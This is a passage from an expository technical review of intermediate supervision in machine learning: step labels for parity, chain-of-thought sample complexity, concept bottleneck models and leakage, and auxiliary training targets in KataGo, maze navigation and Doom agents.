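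Labels for the running parity remove this obstacle. In the string above, the running parity over the relevant positions is 1, then 0, then 1, then 1, where 1 means odd. Each value combines the previous parity with one new bit. If s is the sum of the previous parity and the new bit, then 2(s − 1)² − 1 is +1 when the two are equal and −1 when they differ, so each step is a simple function of two inputs. The learner also has to find only one new position at a time, out of 32.

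Without step labels, the obstacle is gradient descent, which has trouble with parity. Forty labelled strings provide enough data, because each one rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, almost always leaving only the right one out of 601 million. Finding that set also takes little computation, since each string gives a linear equation in arithmetic with only 0 and 1, and a standard method solves such equations quickly.

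### What step labels guarantee

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) formalized and proved this in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*. They arrange the steps as a tree, taking the parities of pairs of relevant bits, then of pairs of results, and so on. Sixteen relevant bits need 15 labels. Each label at the bottom of the tree is the parity of one of only 496 possible pairs of input bits, so the limit on the typical correlation is about 1/22 instead of 1/24,500.

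The theorem covers a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time. With the step labels, the number of training updates it needs to reach any chosen error grows only as a fixed power of the string's length. Without them, gradient descent needs exponentially many updates to do noticeably better than guessing. Wies and colleagues take this second result from earlier work by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and others. It applies to full gradient descent, which averages over all the data at every update. They note that stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small sample per update, can learn parities efficiently if it starts from specially constructed weights.

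During training, the network receives the correct results of the earlier steps, but in use it relies on its own. The proof therefore has to limit how errors build up. If each of the 15 steps is wrong at most 0.1 percent of the time, the chance of any mistake, and therefore of a wrong final answer, is at most 1.5 percent. This bound grows more slowly than the T² bound for plain imitation learning because only the final answer counts here.

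Wies and colleagues extend the result to every function computable in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Such a function has a logic circuit of polynomial size, and the value at each gate can serve as a step label. They also show that, under standard assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory, some of these functions can't be learned from final answers alone by any polynomial-time algorithm. Parity isn't one of them, because an algorithm can learn it in polynomial time by solving the linear equations.

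The extension is limited in practice because someone has to know the circuit and supply the value at every gate. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a few labels would give a similar advantage. The gates also don't have to mean anything to a person. The proof requires each step to depend on only a few earlier values, and human-readable variables may or may not meet that condition.

They trained a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, on strings of 8 to 256 bits. It learned the task easily with step labels, but without them it had learned nothing about 32-bit parity after more than 2 million updates. In successful runs, accuracy usually stayed at chance at first and then quickly rose above 95 percent, as one would expect of a task without partial credit.

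### Verifying a driving system

In parity, one wrong step can spoil the answer, so the chance of error adds up across steps. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, consider a system that fails only when several things go wrong together, so their probabilities multiply. Their example is a car that keeps its lane on a motorway and adjusts its speed to the traffic. An end-to-end network turns camera and radar data directly into steering and acceleration. The alternative has separate modules for detecting vehicles, finding lanes and deciding what to do.

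If a system fails once in a billion situations, it takes about a billion situations to see one failure. Anyone who treats the system as a single unit needs roughly that many just to check its failure rate. With separate modules, they can check the parts. Let z₁ be the event that the detector misses a vehicle and z₂ the event that a vehicle is in a dangerous position. Then

P(z₁ and z₂) = P(z₂) · P(z₁ | z₂) ≤ P(z₂) · P(z₁)

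The inequality assumes that the detector is no more likely to miss a dangerous vehicle than any other. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua find this reasonable because dangerous vehicles are usually close and therefore easy to see. A radar that also has to miss the vehicle adds another factor. In general, if earlier failures raise the probability of the next one by at most a factor c, then for T events

P(all T events) ≤ cᵀ · P(z₁) · P(z₂) · … · P(z_T)

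With three events of probability one in a million and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By their formula, about 16 million situations in which none of the three events occurs are enough to support such a bound with 95 percent confidence. Checking the whole system directly would take nearly 10¹⁸ situations.

The method reduces the data needed for verification. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not show that the modules learn faster, although their title refers to training. The bound is also very sensitive to c. Heavy snow might affect both the camera and the radar, and with c = 1,000 the bound rises to 10⁻⁹, nearly a billion times higher. Measuring c directly requires observing how often rare failures coincide, which takes much of the data that the method was supposed to save.

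Another term covers failures that happen while every module works properly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a sudden tyre explosion as an example and assume that such events are rare enough. But the term also covers any danger the designers didn't think to assign to a module, so it has the same weakness as a concept bottleneck with an incomplete list of features.

### Examples needed as the chain gets longer

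*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies how the number of training examples needed depends on the number of reasoning steps. In its model, which resembles a language model writing out its reasoning, a fixed but unknown rule computes the next symbol from the string so far and adds it to the end. The rule is applied T times, and the last symbol is the answer. The training examples show either the whole chain or only the answer, and in both cases the learner is scored only on the answer.

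Let d be the VC dimension (the measure of flexibility used in the theory of privileged information) of the set of possible rules. A learner trained only on final answers needs a number of examples that grows at most in proportion to T · d. Joshi and colleagues show that some sets of rules require that many. For d = 10 and T = 1,000, there can be a rule on which a learner with fewer than 5,000 examples has at least an 80 percent chance of an error of 25 percent or more.

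When the learner sees the whole chain, the proven bound is proportional to d · log T. The bound is smaller than with answers alone because the learner has fewer strings to consider. Given m complete chains, it knows which mT strings the rule was applied to. If it sees only the answers, it has to consider up to 2ᵀ possible paths for each example. The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of strings, and log(2ᵀ) grows in proportion to T, while log(mT) grows very slowly.

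This is a worst-case advantage, and it can disappear when the set of rules is finite. The same bound then covers both kinds of supervision, and it depends on the logarithm of the number of rules rather than on T, which is why forty strings were enough for parity.

Joshi and colleagues left open whether the log T was necessary and whether growth rates between log T and T could occur without step labels. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran answered both questions in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (April 2026). With complete chains, the number of examples doesn't have to grow with T, as long as d is finite. Their learner splits each chain into T single-step examples and finds a small set of chains from which it can reconstruct all the others. The bound doesn't depend on T because the size of that set doesn't.

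With final answers only, the number of examples needed can grow with the number of steps, T, at almost any rate between constant and linear. In a construction by Hanneke and colleagues, each rule contains a long hidden sequence of bits and reveals the next one at each step. The number of examples grows like T if every position in the sequence can hold a 1, but like √T if ones can appear only at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, or at a shifted copy of those positions. Hanneke and colleagues also prove that no single measure like the VC dimension can both identify all the sets of rules with slower-than-linear growth and bound their rates. So there is no general formula for how many examples step labels will save.

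Their bound for complete chains may not be the best possible. It includes a factor that can be exponentially larger than d for some sets of rules, and it is still unknown whether that factor is ever necessary. They show that it is unnecessary for linear rules. The theory also assumes a finite set of symbols and one correct answer per question, so it doesn't cover tasks like writing a proof, where many answers are acceptable.

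### Computation with and without step labels

Joshi and colleagues consider the computational benefit perhaps the biggest advantage of complete chains. A learner with complete chains can treat every step as an ordinary training example, so if finding a rule that fits single steps is computationally easy, finding one that fits the chains is too.

For linear threshold rules, which add up weighted bits and output 1 if the total is high enough, learning can be very different without the chains. The table gives the learning requirements for rules that read the last d bits, ignoring constants and the required accuracy. The number of examples needed with complete chains reflects the improvement by Hanneke and colleagues.

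| | Final answers only | Complete chains |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | At most about d², however long the chain | About d |
| Computation | No polynomial-time method | Polynomial time |

The lower left entry assumes that certain simple circuits are hard to learn, which would follow from the security of standard encryption methods such as RSA. Unlike the result for parity, it rules out every polynomial-time algorithm, not just gradient descent. A moderate number of final answers contains enough information to learn the task, but no practical method can extract it, and collecting more answers of the same kind wouldn't help.

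### When the step is harder than the answer

Joshi and colleagues also construct a case in which the final answer is trivial but the intermediate step is not. Each of D special strings has a hidden bit. The rule outputs that bit when it reads a special string and 0 when it reads any other string. When the rule is applied twice to a special string, the first step appends the hidden bit. The lengthened string is not special, so the second step outputs 0. Any other string also leads to 0, so a learner can know without seeing any examples that the answer after two steps is always 0.

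Learning the first step takes many more examples because the hidden bits are unrelated. For any learner given fewer than D/2 examples, there is a case in which it has at least a one-in-seven chance of an error rate of 25 percent or more. If D is a million, training a model to predict the first step accurately would take hundreds of thousands of examples, even though the task itself needs none. Hanneke and colleagues give an even more extreme set of rules, for which the answer is trivial after any even number of steps and impossible to learn after any odd number, even with complete chains.

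The harm comes from requiring the model to predict the step. A model that is given the hidden bits but only has to predict the answer can ignore them. A small auxiliary loss is therefore less risky than a bottleneck that must predict every variable correctly, although it can still divert training toward irrelevant variables.

When choosing what to label, it helps to ask whether the answer depends on the variable and whether the variable is easier to learn than the answer. The pentomino shapes meet both criteria. Given the shapes as input, a network learned the comparison in only a few passes through the data, and the lower network learned to recognise the shapes in a single pass through 40,000 images. The hidden bits meet neither criterion. Designers can check both criteria on a small labelled sample before paying to label the whole dataset. They can also train a well-tuned model on final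 answers alone to see whether it needs the labels.

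## Concept bottlenecks for birds, knee X-rays and game-playing agents

In the pentomino puzzle, the names of the shapes contain everything needed to answer the question. Lists of features for photographs and X-rays are rarely that complete, and a concept bottleneck is supposed to use only the listed features. Koh and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks on their knee X-rays and on a second task, identifying birds.

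The bird dataset contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers, who were not bird experts, had labelled each photograph with 312 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The labels were noisy, since one person might call a belly red and another might call it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if most crows were labelled "black wings", every crow got that label. They kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species had. The resulting labels describe whole species, unlike the knee labels, which describe individual X-rays.

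The paper calls these features concepts and compares the three versions of the bottleneck from the knee example, in which g predicts the concepts and f predicts the answer from them. In the independent version, f learns from true concepts but receives predicted ones at test time. In the sequential version, f learns from g's outputs and can adapt to g's mistakes. In the joint version, g can also adjust its concepts to suit the final task, and a larger λ, the weight on the concept loss, limits this adjustment. Koh and colleagues chose a λ of 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds.

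The table gives the error on new images. For knees, this is the root mean square error, roughly the typical distance between the predicted and true grade on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Training | Knees | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| End-to-end | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| End-to-end, without the narrow layer | 0.443 | 17.3% |
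| Auxiliary loss | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On knees, the sequential and joint bottlenecks had about 5 percent less error than the end-to-end network, a difference much larger than the variation between random starts. On birds, every bottleneck did worse than end-to-end training. The narrow layer wasn't to blame, since the end-to-end network did about equally well with and without it. The labels weren't to blame either, because the best bird model used them in an auxiliary loss. What hurt was having to make the decision through them. (The auxiliary model had an extra setting to tune, which may account for some of its lead.)

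Correcting a bottleneck's concepts while it is in use can make its predictions much more accurate. Replacing just two of the predicted knee concepts with their true values reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

### Fewer X-rays, more labels

The sequential bottleneck graded knees as well with about 5,300 training X-rays, roughly a quarter of the data, as the end-to-end network did with all 21,340. But each X-ray came with ten concept labels as well as a grade, so the bottleneck needed nearly three times as many labels. The extra labelling is worthwhile only where new X-rays are expensive. Koh and colleagues tuned both methods on the full dataset and did not retune them for smaller ones, so the comparison doesn't unfairly favour the bottleneck.

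They offer a partial explanation based on linear regression. Suppose d input values determine k concepts, and the concepts determine the target, with some noise at each stage. Given plenty of data, the error above the best possible satisfies

excess error of independent bottleneck / excess error of end-to-end model ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_C² is the noise in the concepts and σ_Y² the noise in the target. The end-to-end model has to estimate d weights from a target that contains both kinds of noise. The bottleneck faces only the concept noise when it learns to predict the concepts. It meets the target noise later, when it has just k weights left to estimate. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and a σ_C² one tenth of σ_Y², the ratio is at most 0.1. If the two are equally noisy, it is about 0.5, which in this setting means that half as much data is enough.

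It is unclear how well this fits the knee X-rays. Two radiologists graded each X-ray, and a third settled important disagreements, but only one radiologist read most of the other features, so the concepts may be no less noisy than the grade. The formula also assumes that the target depends on the input only through the concepts.

Koh and colleagues found no comparable saving in training data on birds, where the joint bottleneck was only slightly better than end-to-end training when data were scarce. A likely reason is that the labels were set by majority vote within each species, so all training photographs of a species share the same 112 labels. These labels show which species resemble each other but add nothing about the individual photograph.

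The bottlenecks clearly did better when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and gave each species its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The end-to-end network's error was 62.7 percent, compared with 48 to 50 percent for the bottlenecks. In training, the background identified the species perfectly but was a poor guide to wing colour, because species with black wings appeared in front of many backgrounds. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment, and they didn't include the auxiliary loss, which might have given the same protection.

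### When two classes share every concept

Suppose two equally common species both have black wings, a hooked beak and no crest, and the list contains only these three concepts. A perfect g outputs (1, 1, 0) for every photograph of either species. Since f receives the same input each time, it has to give the same answer and is wrong half the time. Neither more data nor a more powerful f would help. An end-to-end network could tell the birds apart by size.

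In general, the lowest possible error for a predictor that sees only the concepts is

1 − Σ_c max_y P(y, c)

For each combination of concepts c, the best it can do is choose the most common class y. If the two species make up 10 percent of all photographs and every other species has its own combination, the error can't go below 5 percent.

Radiologists grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4, but the medical study that collected the X-rays recorded most of the features used as concepts only for patients who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some point. Koh and colleagues, following earlier work, set the missing features to zero. The concepts then couldn't distinguish most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so the researchers merged the two grades. The bottleneck's good results on knees are therefore for a task they had adapted to fit the concepts.

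Koh and colleagues also dropped 8 of the 18 recorded features because very few X-rays showed them. The network had too few examples to learn these features, and including them made the grades less accurate.

### Side channels

Another way to deal with an incomplete list of concepts is to give f other information as well. In a model with a side channel, f receives the concepts plus some unnamed values that a network computes from the image. Concept embeddings have a similar effect. For each concept, the model computes two lists of numbers from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and passes f a mixture of the two, weighted by the concept's predicted probability. Two species with black wings can therefore have different numbers for "black wings", which lets f tell them apart.

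With a side channel, the concepts may no longer explain the prediction. Debot and Marra (2025) measure this in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* by replacing the side channel with a value that doesn't depend on the image. Their score is the share of predictions that stay the same, so a pure bottleneck scores 100 percent.

Debot and Marra tested five kinds of model on celebrity photographs, where the concepts are incomplete, and on adding two handwritten digits, where the concepts (the digits) are sufficient. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, even for addition, where some of them didn't need it. They then added a penalty for any difference between the predictions with and without the side channel. On the celebrity photographs, the penalty lowered the best linear model's accuracy by only 0.19 percentage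 points, from 84.94 to 84.75 percent, and made the model much easier to interpret. Its large weights for judging whether someone was young were now on concepts such as grey hair, whereas many of the largest had previously been on unnamed values.

For addition, the linear model could be accurate or independent of its side channel, but not both, because the side channel makes up for the simplicity of f. Suppose the answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear rule on the concepts gets at most three of the four cases right, but it can solve the task if the side channel supplies "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". A neural network doesn't need this help, but people can't easily follow how it combines the concepts. On addition, however, Debot and Marra's model with logic rules taken from a decision tree was both almost perfectly accurate and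 almost independent of its side channel.

Even when a model's rules are readable, the way it reaches a decision may not be. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which a network uses an unnamed embedding to help select a logic rule for each prediction. This makes high accuracy possible with any list of concepts, and a person can read the selected rule. But Debot and Marra point out, about a similar model, that a network could supply the rule "always yes" whenever the answer is yes, in which case the concepts would play no part in the decision.

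### Leakage

Extra information can also get through a bottleneck that has no side channel, which researchers call leakage. Suppose g outputs 0.9 for "black wings" on one of the two species and 0.7 on the other. Both round to yes, so the concept predictions count as perfectly accurate, but f can separate the species by checking whether the value is above 0.8.

Joint training can strongly encourage it. With the usual logarithmic loss, lowering the output from 0.9 to 0.7 increases the concept loss by about 0.25. When λ is 0.01, that adds only 0.0025 to the total loss, while telling two equally common species apart can reduce the task loss by as much as 0.69.

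Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training never imposes a real bottleneck. The concept loss requires each unit to contain enough information to predict its concept, but doesn't stop the unit from containing more. In the worst case, a single unit could encode the entire image. Extra information leaks in when the concepts don't fully determine the answer, as is usual in practice. Concept embeddings can make this leakage worse because they have more capacity.

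One solution is to round each concept to yes or no before passing it to f. Debot and Marra did this in their experiments, so any extra information had to go through the side channel. Almudévar and colleagues instead add a third loss, which pulls each unit towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. This loss penalises giving the two black-winged species different values.

Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with a λ of only 0.01, giving it the true concepts slightly increased its error. Even an accurate concept prediction may not be based on the relevant part of the image. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, report that bottleneck models kept predicting concepts after researchers covered the parts of the image that showed those concepts. The majority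 vote on the bird labels probably encourages this, because a crow keeps its beak label even in photographs where the beak is hidden.

The three training schemes provide a rough test of whether the bottlenecks' accuracy depends on leakage. The independent f is trained only on true concepts, so it can't learn to decode hidden information in g's outputs. On knee X-rays, it still did as well as the end-to-end network, so leakage wasn't necessary there. On birds, its error was 24.0 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for the end-to-end network. Joint training, which lets g encode extra information that f learns to decode, closed most of that gap by reducing the error to 19.9 percent. Leakage may explain much of the improvement, but perhaps not all, since the joint model also predicted the concepts slightly more accurately.

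### Concepts for agents

An agent can also have a concept bottleneck between what it observes and what it does. One network turns the observation into concepts, such as the position of a key, and another uses them to choose an action. The usual method adds a concept loss to the reinforcement learning loss. This requires concept labels for every situation the agent encounters in training, and there are often millions of these situations.

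*LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of labels in three ways. It spreads the labelling over all of training, because an untrained agent rarely reaches the later parts of a task. DAgger collects labels in situations the learner itself reaches for a similar reason. LICORICE also skips situations at random, since successive frames are nearly identical. Finally, it trains several concept predictors and requests labels where they disagree most. If three out of five predict that a door is open and two that it is closed, the disagreement score is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

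Across five environments, with five seeds each, the method needed at most 500 labels in three and at most 5,000 in the two more complex ones. Ye and colleagues report that this came "at no cost to performance", but they compared the method with an agent trained with the true concepts, not with an end-to-end agent. In Pong, the agent trained with the true concepts scored 21, the highest possible score, so an end-to-end agent might have learned faster but could not have scored higher. In Boxing it scored 86 out of 100, so a bottleneck could lower scores there without this comparison showing it. Ye and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the labeller, and it worked well in some environments but not in others.

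An incomplete list of concepts is a bigger problem for agents because a concept may matter only many steps later. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, considers a complete list unrealistic in reinforcement learning and adds a channel for information the concepts miss. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, instead try to choose the best concepts from a larger set, on the principle that situations with the same concept values should call for the same action.

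They measure how far a list falls short with a quantity ε. For any two situations with the same concept values, ε is the most that the value of an action (the total future reward it leads to) can differ between them. The reward lost by using the concepts is then at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

where γ, the discount, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If ε is zero, the best policy on the concepts is as good as the best policy on the full observation.

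Their example has four positions in a ring. The agent can move left, move right or stay, and it receives a reward of 1 for each step that it begins in an odd-numbered position. A discount factor γ of 0.9 reproduces their figures. If the agent's only concept is whether its position is even, it can stay on odd positions and leave even ones, for an average total discounted reward of 9.5, the best possible. If its only concept is whether the position is divisible by 3, it can't distinguish positions 1, 2 and 4, so it leaves position 1 when it should stay, and the average falls to 9.1.

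In the second case, ε is 1.9, because staying is worth 10 in position 1 and 8.1 in position 2. The bound on the loss is therefore 380, although the total reward can't exceed 10 and the actual loss is at most 0.9. So the bound can help rank lists of concepts, but here it gives no useful estimate of how much reward the agent will lose by using a list.

Raman and colleagues built a selection algorithm on this idea. When it chose a quarter of the candidate concepts and concept predictions were perfect, it beat the best of three simpler methods by 5 to 159 percent in four of five environments. These gains are over other ways of choosing concepts, not over an agent without a bottleneck. In a grid world, more accurate concept predictions made the agent learn faster, while a longer list of concepts raised its final performance. A short list can therefore limit an agent however long it trains. In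 the pole-balancing task CartPole, an agent with two concepts never scored above 38 out of 100.

They also applied the algorithm to the birds. When set to choose 112 of the original 312 attributes, it selected the same ones as Koh and colleagues. Using only 80 attributes came within 0.6 percent of the full list's performance. The match with Koh and colleagues is less impressive than it seems, because they had only removed the rare attributes, and choosing the attributes that vary most gave the same list.

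### A bottleneck without names

Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, found no measurable loss from a bottleneck in Go on a 7-by-7 board. Pravetz trained ordinary agents, then sorted their internal representations of board positions into 64 clusters. A new policy had to choose its move from the cluster number alone. For an agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the bottlenecked policy won 99.1 percent of games against the program GnuGo, compared with 98.5 percent for the original agent. With another algorithm, DQN, the bottlenecked policy won 64.1 percent and the original agent 54.5 percent. Pravetz attributes the DQN difference to random exploratory moves that the original agent was probably still making during the test.

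This is weak evidence that interpretability doesn't reduce performance. The clusters have no human-given names, and they come from an agent that had already learned the game without a bottleneck. The opponent was also too easy to beat. One bottleneck policy received the same cluster number in every position, so it always made the same choice, and it still won 98 percent of its games. Against this opponent, a bottleneck could discard almost everything about the board without affecting the win rate.

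The same method failed on the Atari game Breakout, where the PPO agent's reward per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3, the same as for random play. Pravetz explains that the right move depends on where the ball is heading, and the clusters grouped together frames that looked similar but required opposite moves. The two black-winged species posed the same problem, but here the ball's velocity is an obvious concept to add. Raman and colleagues included it among their candidate concepts for Pong and calculated it from two successive frames.

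## Auxiliary targets in Go, maze navigation and Doom

The best bird classifier in Koh and colleagues' experiments used the concepts only in an auxiliary loss. Game-playing agents can also learn from an auxiliary loss, often without human labeling, because the game program already tracks facts such as whether an enemy is in view.

### Who owns each point on the board

KataGo, an open-source Go program described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020), learns by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Given a position, a neural network predicts good moves and the eventual winner. A search uses these predictions to explore possible continuations and pick a move. The network then trains on the moves the search favored and on the results of finished games. Each game has many moves but only one result, which is a noisy guide to any single position because a later blunder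 can lose a winning game.

The result follows from simpler facts, however. At the end of a game, a player scores one point for each place on the board that they occupy or surround. The second player also gets a compensation, typically 7.5 points, and the higher total wins. So Wu added outputs that predict who will own each point and what the final score will be. The ownership loss is

−(1.5/b²) Σ_l Σ_p o(l, p) · log ô(l, p)

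where b is the width of the board, o(l, p) is 1 if player p ends up owning point l, 0 if not and ½ if the players share it, and ô is the network's prediction. Because of the division by b², the ownership predictions together have the same weight, 1.5, as the prediction of the winner.

Two smaller losses, each with a weight of 0.02, cover the score. With p(x) equal to 1 for the true score difference and 0 for all others, they are

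−0.02 Σ_x p(x) · log p̂(x)
0.02 Σ_x ( Σ_{y<x} (p(y) − p̂(y)) )²

The first loss depends only on the probability the network gives to the exact final score. Suppose Black wins by 5 and the network gives that score a probability of 1 percent. The first loss is the same whether the other 99 percent is on a win by 6 or a win by 40. The second loss, before weighting, is about 1 for the win by 6 and 34 for the win by 40, so it moves the prediction towards the actual score.

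Ownership targets help with credit assignment. Suppose the network gives Black a 90 percent chance of winning and expects Black to own 195 of the 361 points, including 20 in one corner, and to win by 21.5. White captures the corner, and Black loses by 18.5. The result alone produces a single error of 0.9, and the gradient from that error changes every feature that contributed to the prediction, including correct judgements about the rest of the board. The real mistake stands out only after many more games with the same kind of corner in different surroundings. Ownership targets produce a large error at each of the 20 corner points and a small one almost everywhere else. Wu argues that the network should therefore need fewer games to correct its judgement.

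### How much the Go targets helped

Wu trained versions of KataGo for about two days each, leaving a different component out of each one. The table shows their ratings after the same amount of self-play computation, and how much longer each took than the full version to reach the same rating.

| Component removed | Elo rating | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1329 | 1.00× |
| Ownership and score targets | 1139 | 1.65× |
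| Layers that share whole-board information | 1153 | 1.60× |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1168 | 1.55× |
| Mix of long and short searches | 1242 | 1.37× |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 1255 | 1.30× |
| Forced exploration and cleaned-up move targets | 1276 | 1.25× |

On the Elo scale, a gap of 190 points means the stronger player wins about 75 percent of games. The ownership and score targets made the largest difference of the six, and they still helped at the end of the runs, when the programs were about as strong as human professionals. Predicting the opponent's reply, another human-readable target, also helped, although KataGo never uses that prediction to choose a move.

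This is a good comparison by the standards of the field. The labels took no extra work to obtain, the versions otherwise had the same settings, and the ratings are based on about 147,000 games. But each row comes from one training run, so the games measure only the strength of those particular networks, and the table doesn't show how much a different random start would have changed the result. Wu also removed the ownership and score targets together, so their separate contributions are unknown.

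Wu also did not try scrambled labels, such as 361 fixed mixtures of the ownership values. If Wu's explanation is right, the mixtures should help less, because a misjudged corner would cause errors in all of them. Ownership would then be a better target because it divides the result into local parts. People find ownership easy to read for much the same reason, but the readability itself would not help the network learn.

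Wu's general heuristic is that predicting individual events will probably help if the target is their sum or depends on all or any of them happening. Predicting events that correlate strongly with the target will probably help too. The Pentomino puzzle fits this heuristic because its answer is yes only if the first shape matches the second and the second matches the third.

KataGo is still in training, and volunteers have contributed more than 106 million self-play games since November 2020. According to KataGo's training site, self-play switched to transformer networks in August 2026, and the program can predict score and territory. The ownership and score targets are therefore very likely still in use, but the factor of 1.65 comes from short runs with small convolutional networks and may not apply to the current ones. According to KataGo's methods page, the developers have also added similar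 targets that predict how the search will judge the position and score about 6, 16 and 50 turns later. These seem to speed up training slightly, though the developers haven't fully retested them on recent networks.

### Depth and loop closure in mazes

In a maze, the final result gives even less information about individual decisions, because an agent may walk for a long time before it finds anything. Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, trained agents in five 3D mazes with a first-person view. Reaching the goal earned 10 points and sent the agent to a new starting place to find the goal again. Pieces of fruit were worth 1 or 2 points. In some mazes the goal stayed in one place, and in others it moved at the start of each episode.

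They tested two auxiliary targets:

- Depth, meaning how far away things are. The agent predicted it at 64 places in the image, choosing one of eight distance bands for each.
- Loop closure, meaning whether the agent had returned to a place it had visited before. The label was 1 if the agent was within one square of an earlier position and had been more than two squares away in between.

Both labels came from the simulator. The agents had a two-layer memory and also received their own velocity, last action and last reward. The table gives the area under the learning curve, which is larger for agents that learn fast or finish with a high score. Each figure averages the best 5 of 64 runs with randomly chosen settings.

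| Maze | No auxiliary target | Depth | Depth (two outputs) and loop closure | Reward prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-shaped, moving goal | 143.3 | 203.5 | 199.9 | 128.2 |
| Small, fixed goal | 60.1 | 104.3 | 102.3 | 86.9 |
| Large, fixed goal | 59.9 | 157.6 | 156.1 | 100.6 |
| Small, moving goal | 45.5 | 71.1 | 64.2 | 54.4 |
| Large, moving goal | 37.0 | 82.1 | 78.5 | 68.3 |

Depth prediction increased the area by 42 to 163 percent, but the agents did not all train on the same rewards. Those in the first and last columns trained with clipped rewards, which gave a goal no more reward than an apple. Mirowski and colleagues clipped the rewards because learning was unstable otherwise. The agents that predicted depth were stable enough to learn from the unclipped rewards, so part of their advantage may come from the better reward signal that depth prediction made usable.

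An agent that predicted only depth, from the upper memory layer, did better in every maze than an agent with three outputs, which predicted depth from two places in the network and also predicted loop closure. Adding the loop closure output to the two depth outputs increased the area under the learning curve by 1 to 5 percent.

An auxiliary loss also trains the network more per frame, since it learns from depth as well as reward. Mirowski and colleagues checked whether this explained the gain by giving a simpler agent without auxiliary targets twice as many frames in the large maze with a moving goal. Its score rose from 57 to 90, still below the 103 the depth agent reached with half the frames. The simpler agent also lacked the depth agent's second memory layer and velocity input, so the remaining gap isn't entirely due to depth.

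They also tried to read the agents' positions from their internal activations. In that maze, a simple classifier found the right square 72 percent of the time for the depth agent and 33 percent for the simpler agent, although neither had been trained to report it. Depth prediction seems to have helped the agent learn where it was. But in the I-shaped maze, where opposite arms look nearly identical and call for the same turns, the simpler agent scored lower even though its position was easier to read.

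### Spotting enemies in Doom

*Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lample and Chaplot, 2016) used a single yes-or-no label in training an agent to play deathmatches in the shooting game Doom, where the aim is to kill as many opponents as possible. An agent trained only on reward fired constantly and relied on opponents walking into the line of fire. A small penalty for using ammunition didn't stop this, and a large one made the agent stop shooting altogether.

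Lample and Chaplot suspected that their Doom agent couldn't recognise enemies. They changed the game engine to report which objects were visible in each frame, and used only the presence of an enemy as a training label. The network's image layers fed two branches. One had a memory and chose actions, while the other predicted whether an enemy was in view. After 65 hours of training, the best ratio of kills to deaths was below 2 without the enemy label and above 4 with it. These are the highest points on noisy training curves, so the exact ratios are somewhat uncertain.

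The prediction was useful in two other ways. Its accuracy levelled off within a few hours, while full training took up to a week, so the researchers could reject bad settings early. For example, accuracy reached 90 percent with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but only 70 percent without it. In the finished agent, the prediction also helped determine which of two networks was in control. A network trained to explore took over when no enemy was in view or the ammunition had run out. On maps the agent had never seen, this raised the ratio of kills to deaths from 3.12 to 6.94. The agent's actions now depended directly on enemy detection, so a wrong prediction could put the wrong network in control.

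### The same variable as a target and as an input

Mirowski and colleagues found that a navigation agent given depth as an input learned less well than one that saw only the colour image and had to predict depth. Lample and Chaplot similarly found that supplying the game features as an input in Doom brought no improvement, and neither did having a separate network predict them and pass them to the agent's memory.

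In both games, the image already contains most of the information in the variable. A single frame is usually enough to estimate depth, and it shows any enemy in view. Giving the agent the variable as an input therefore adds little new information, and the agent still has to learn from sparse rewards how to use it. Training the agent to predict depth produces 64 errors for every frame, whether or not the agent has found a goal, and these errors train the layers that the policy uses. Lample and Chaplot concluded that sharing those layers was decisive.

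When the agent cannot observe a variable, providing it as an input could easily work better than training the agent to predict it. Prediction training would not let the agent see through a wall, whereas an input would provide the missing information. When that information is available only during training, developers can instead give it to a privileged critic, a value function that the finished agent doesn't need.

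### Targets not chosen for their meaning

UNREAL, an agent from DeepMind, learns from auxiliary targets that need no labels from the simulator. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, gave it three extra tasks:

1. In pixel control, the network divides the centre of the screen into a 20-by-20 grid and learns, for each cell, which actions would change its pixels the most. The agent never carries out these 400 policies.
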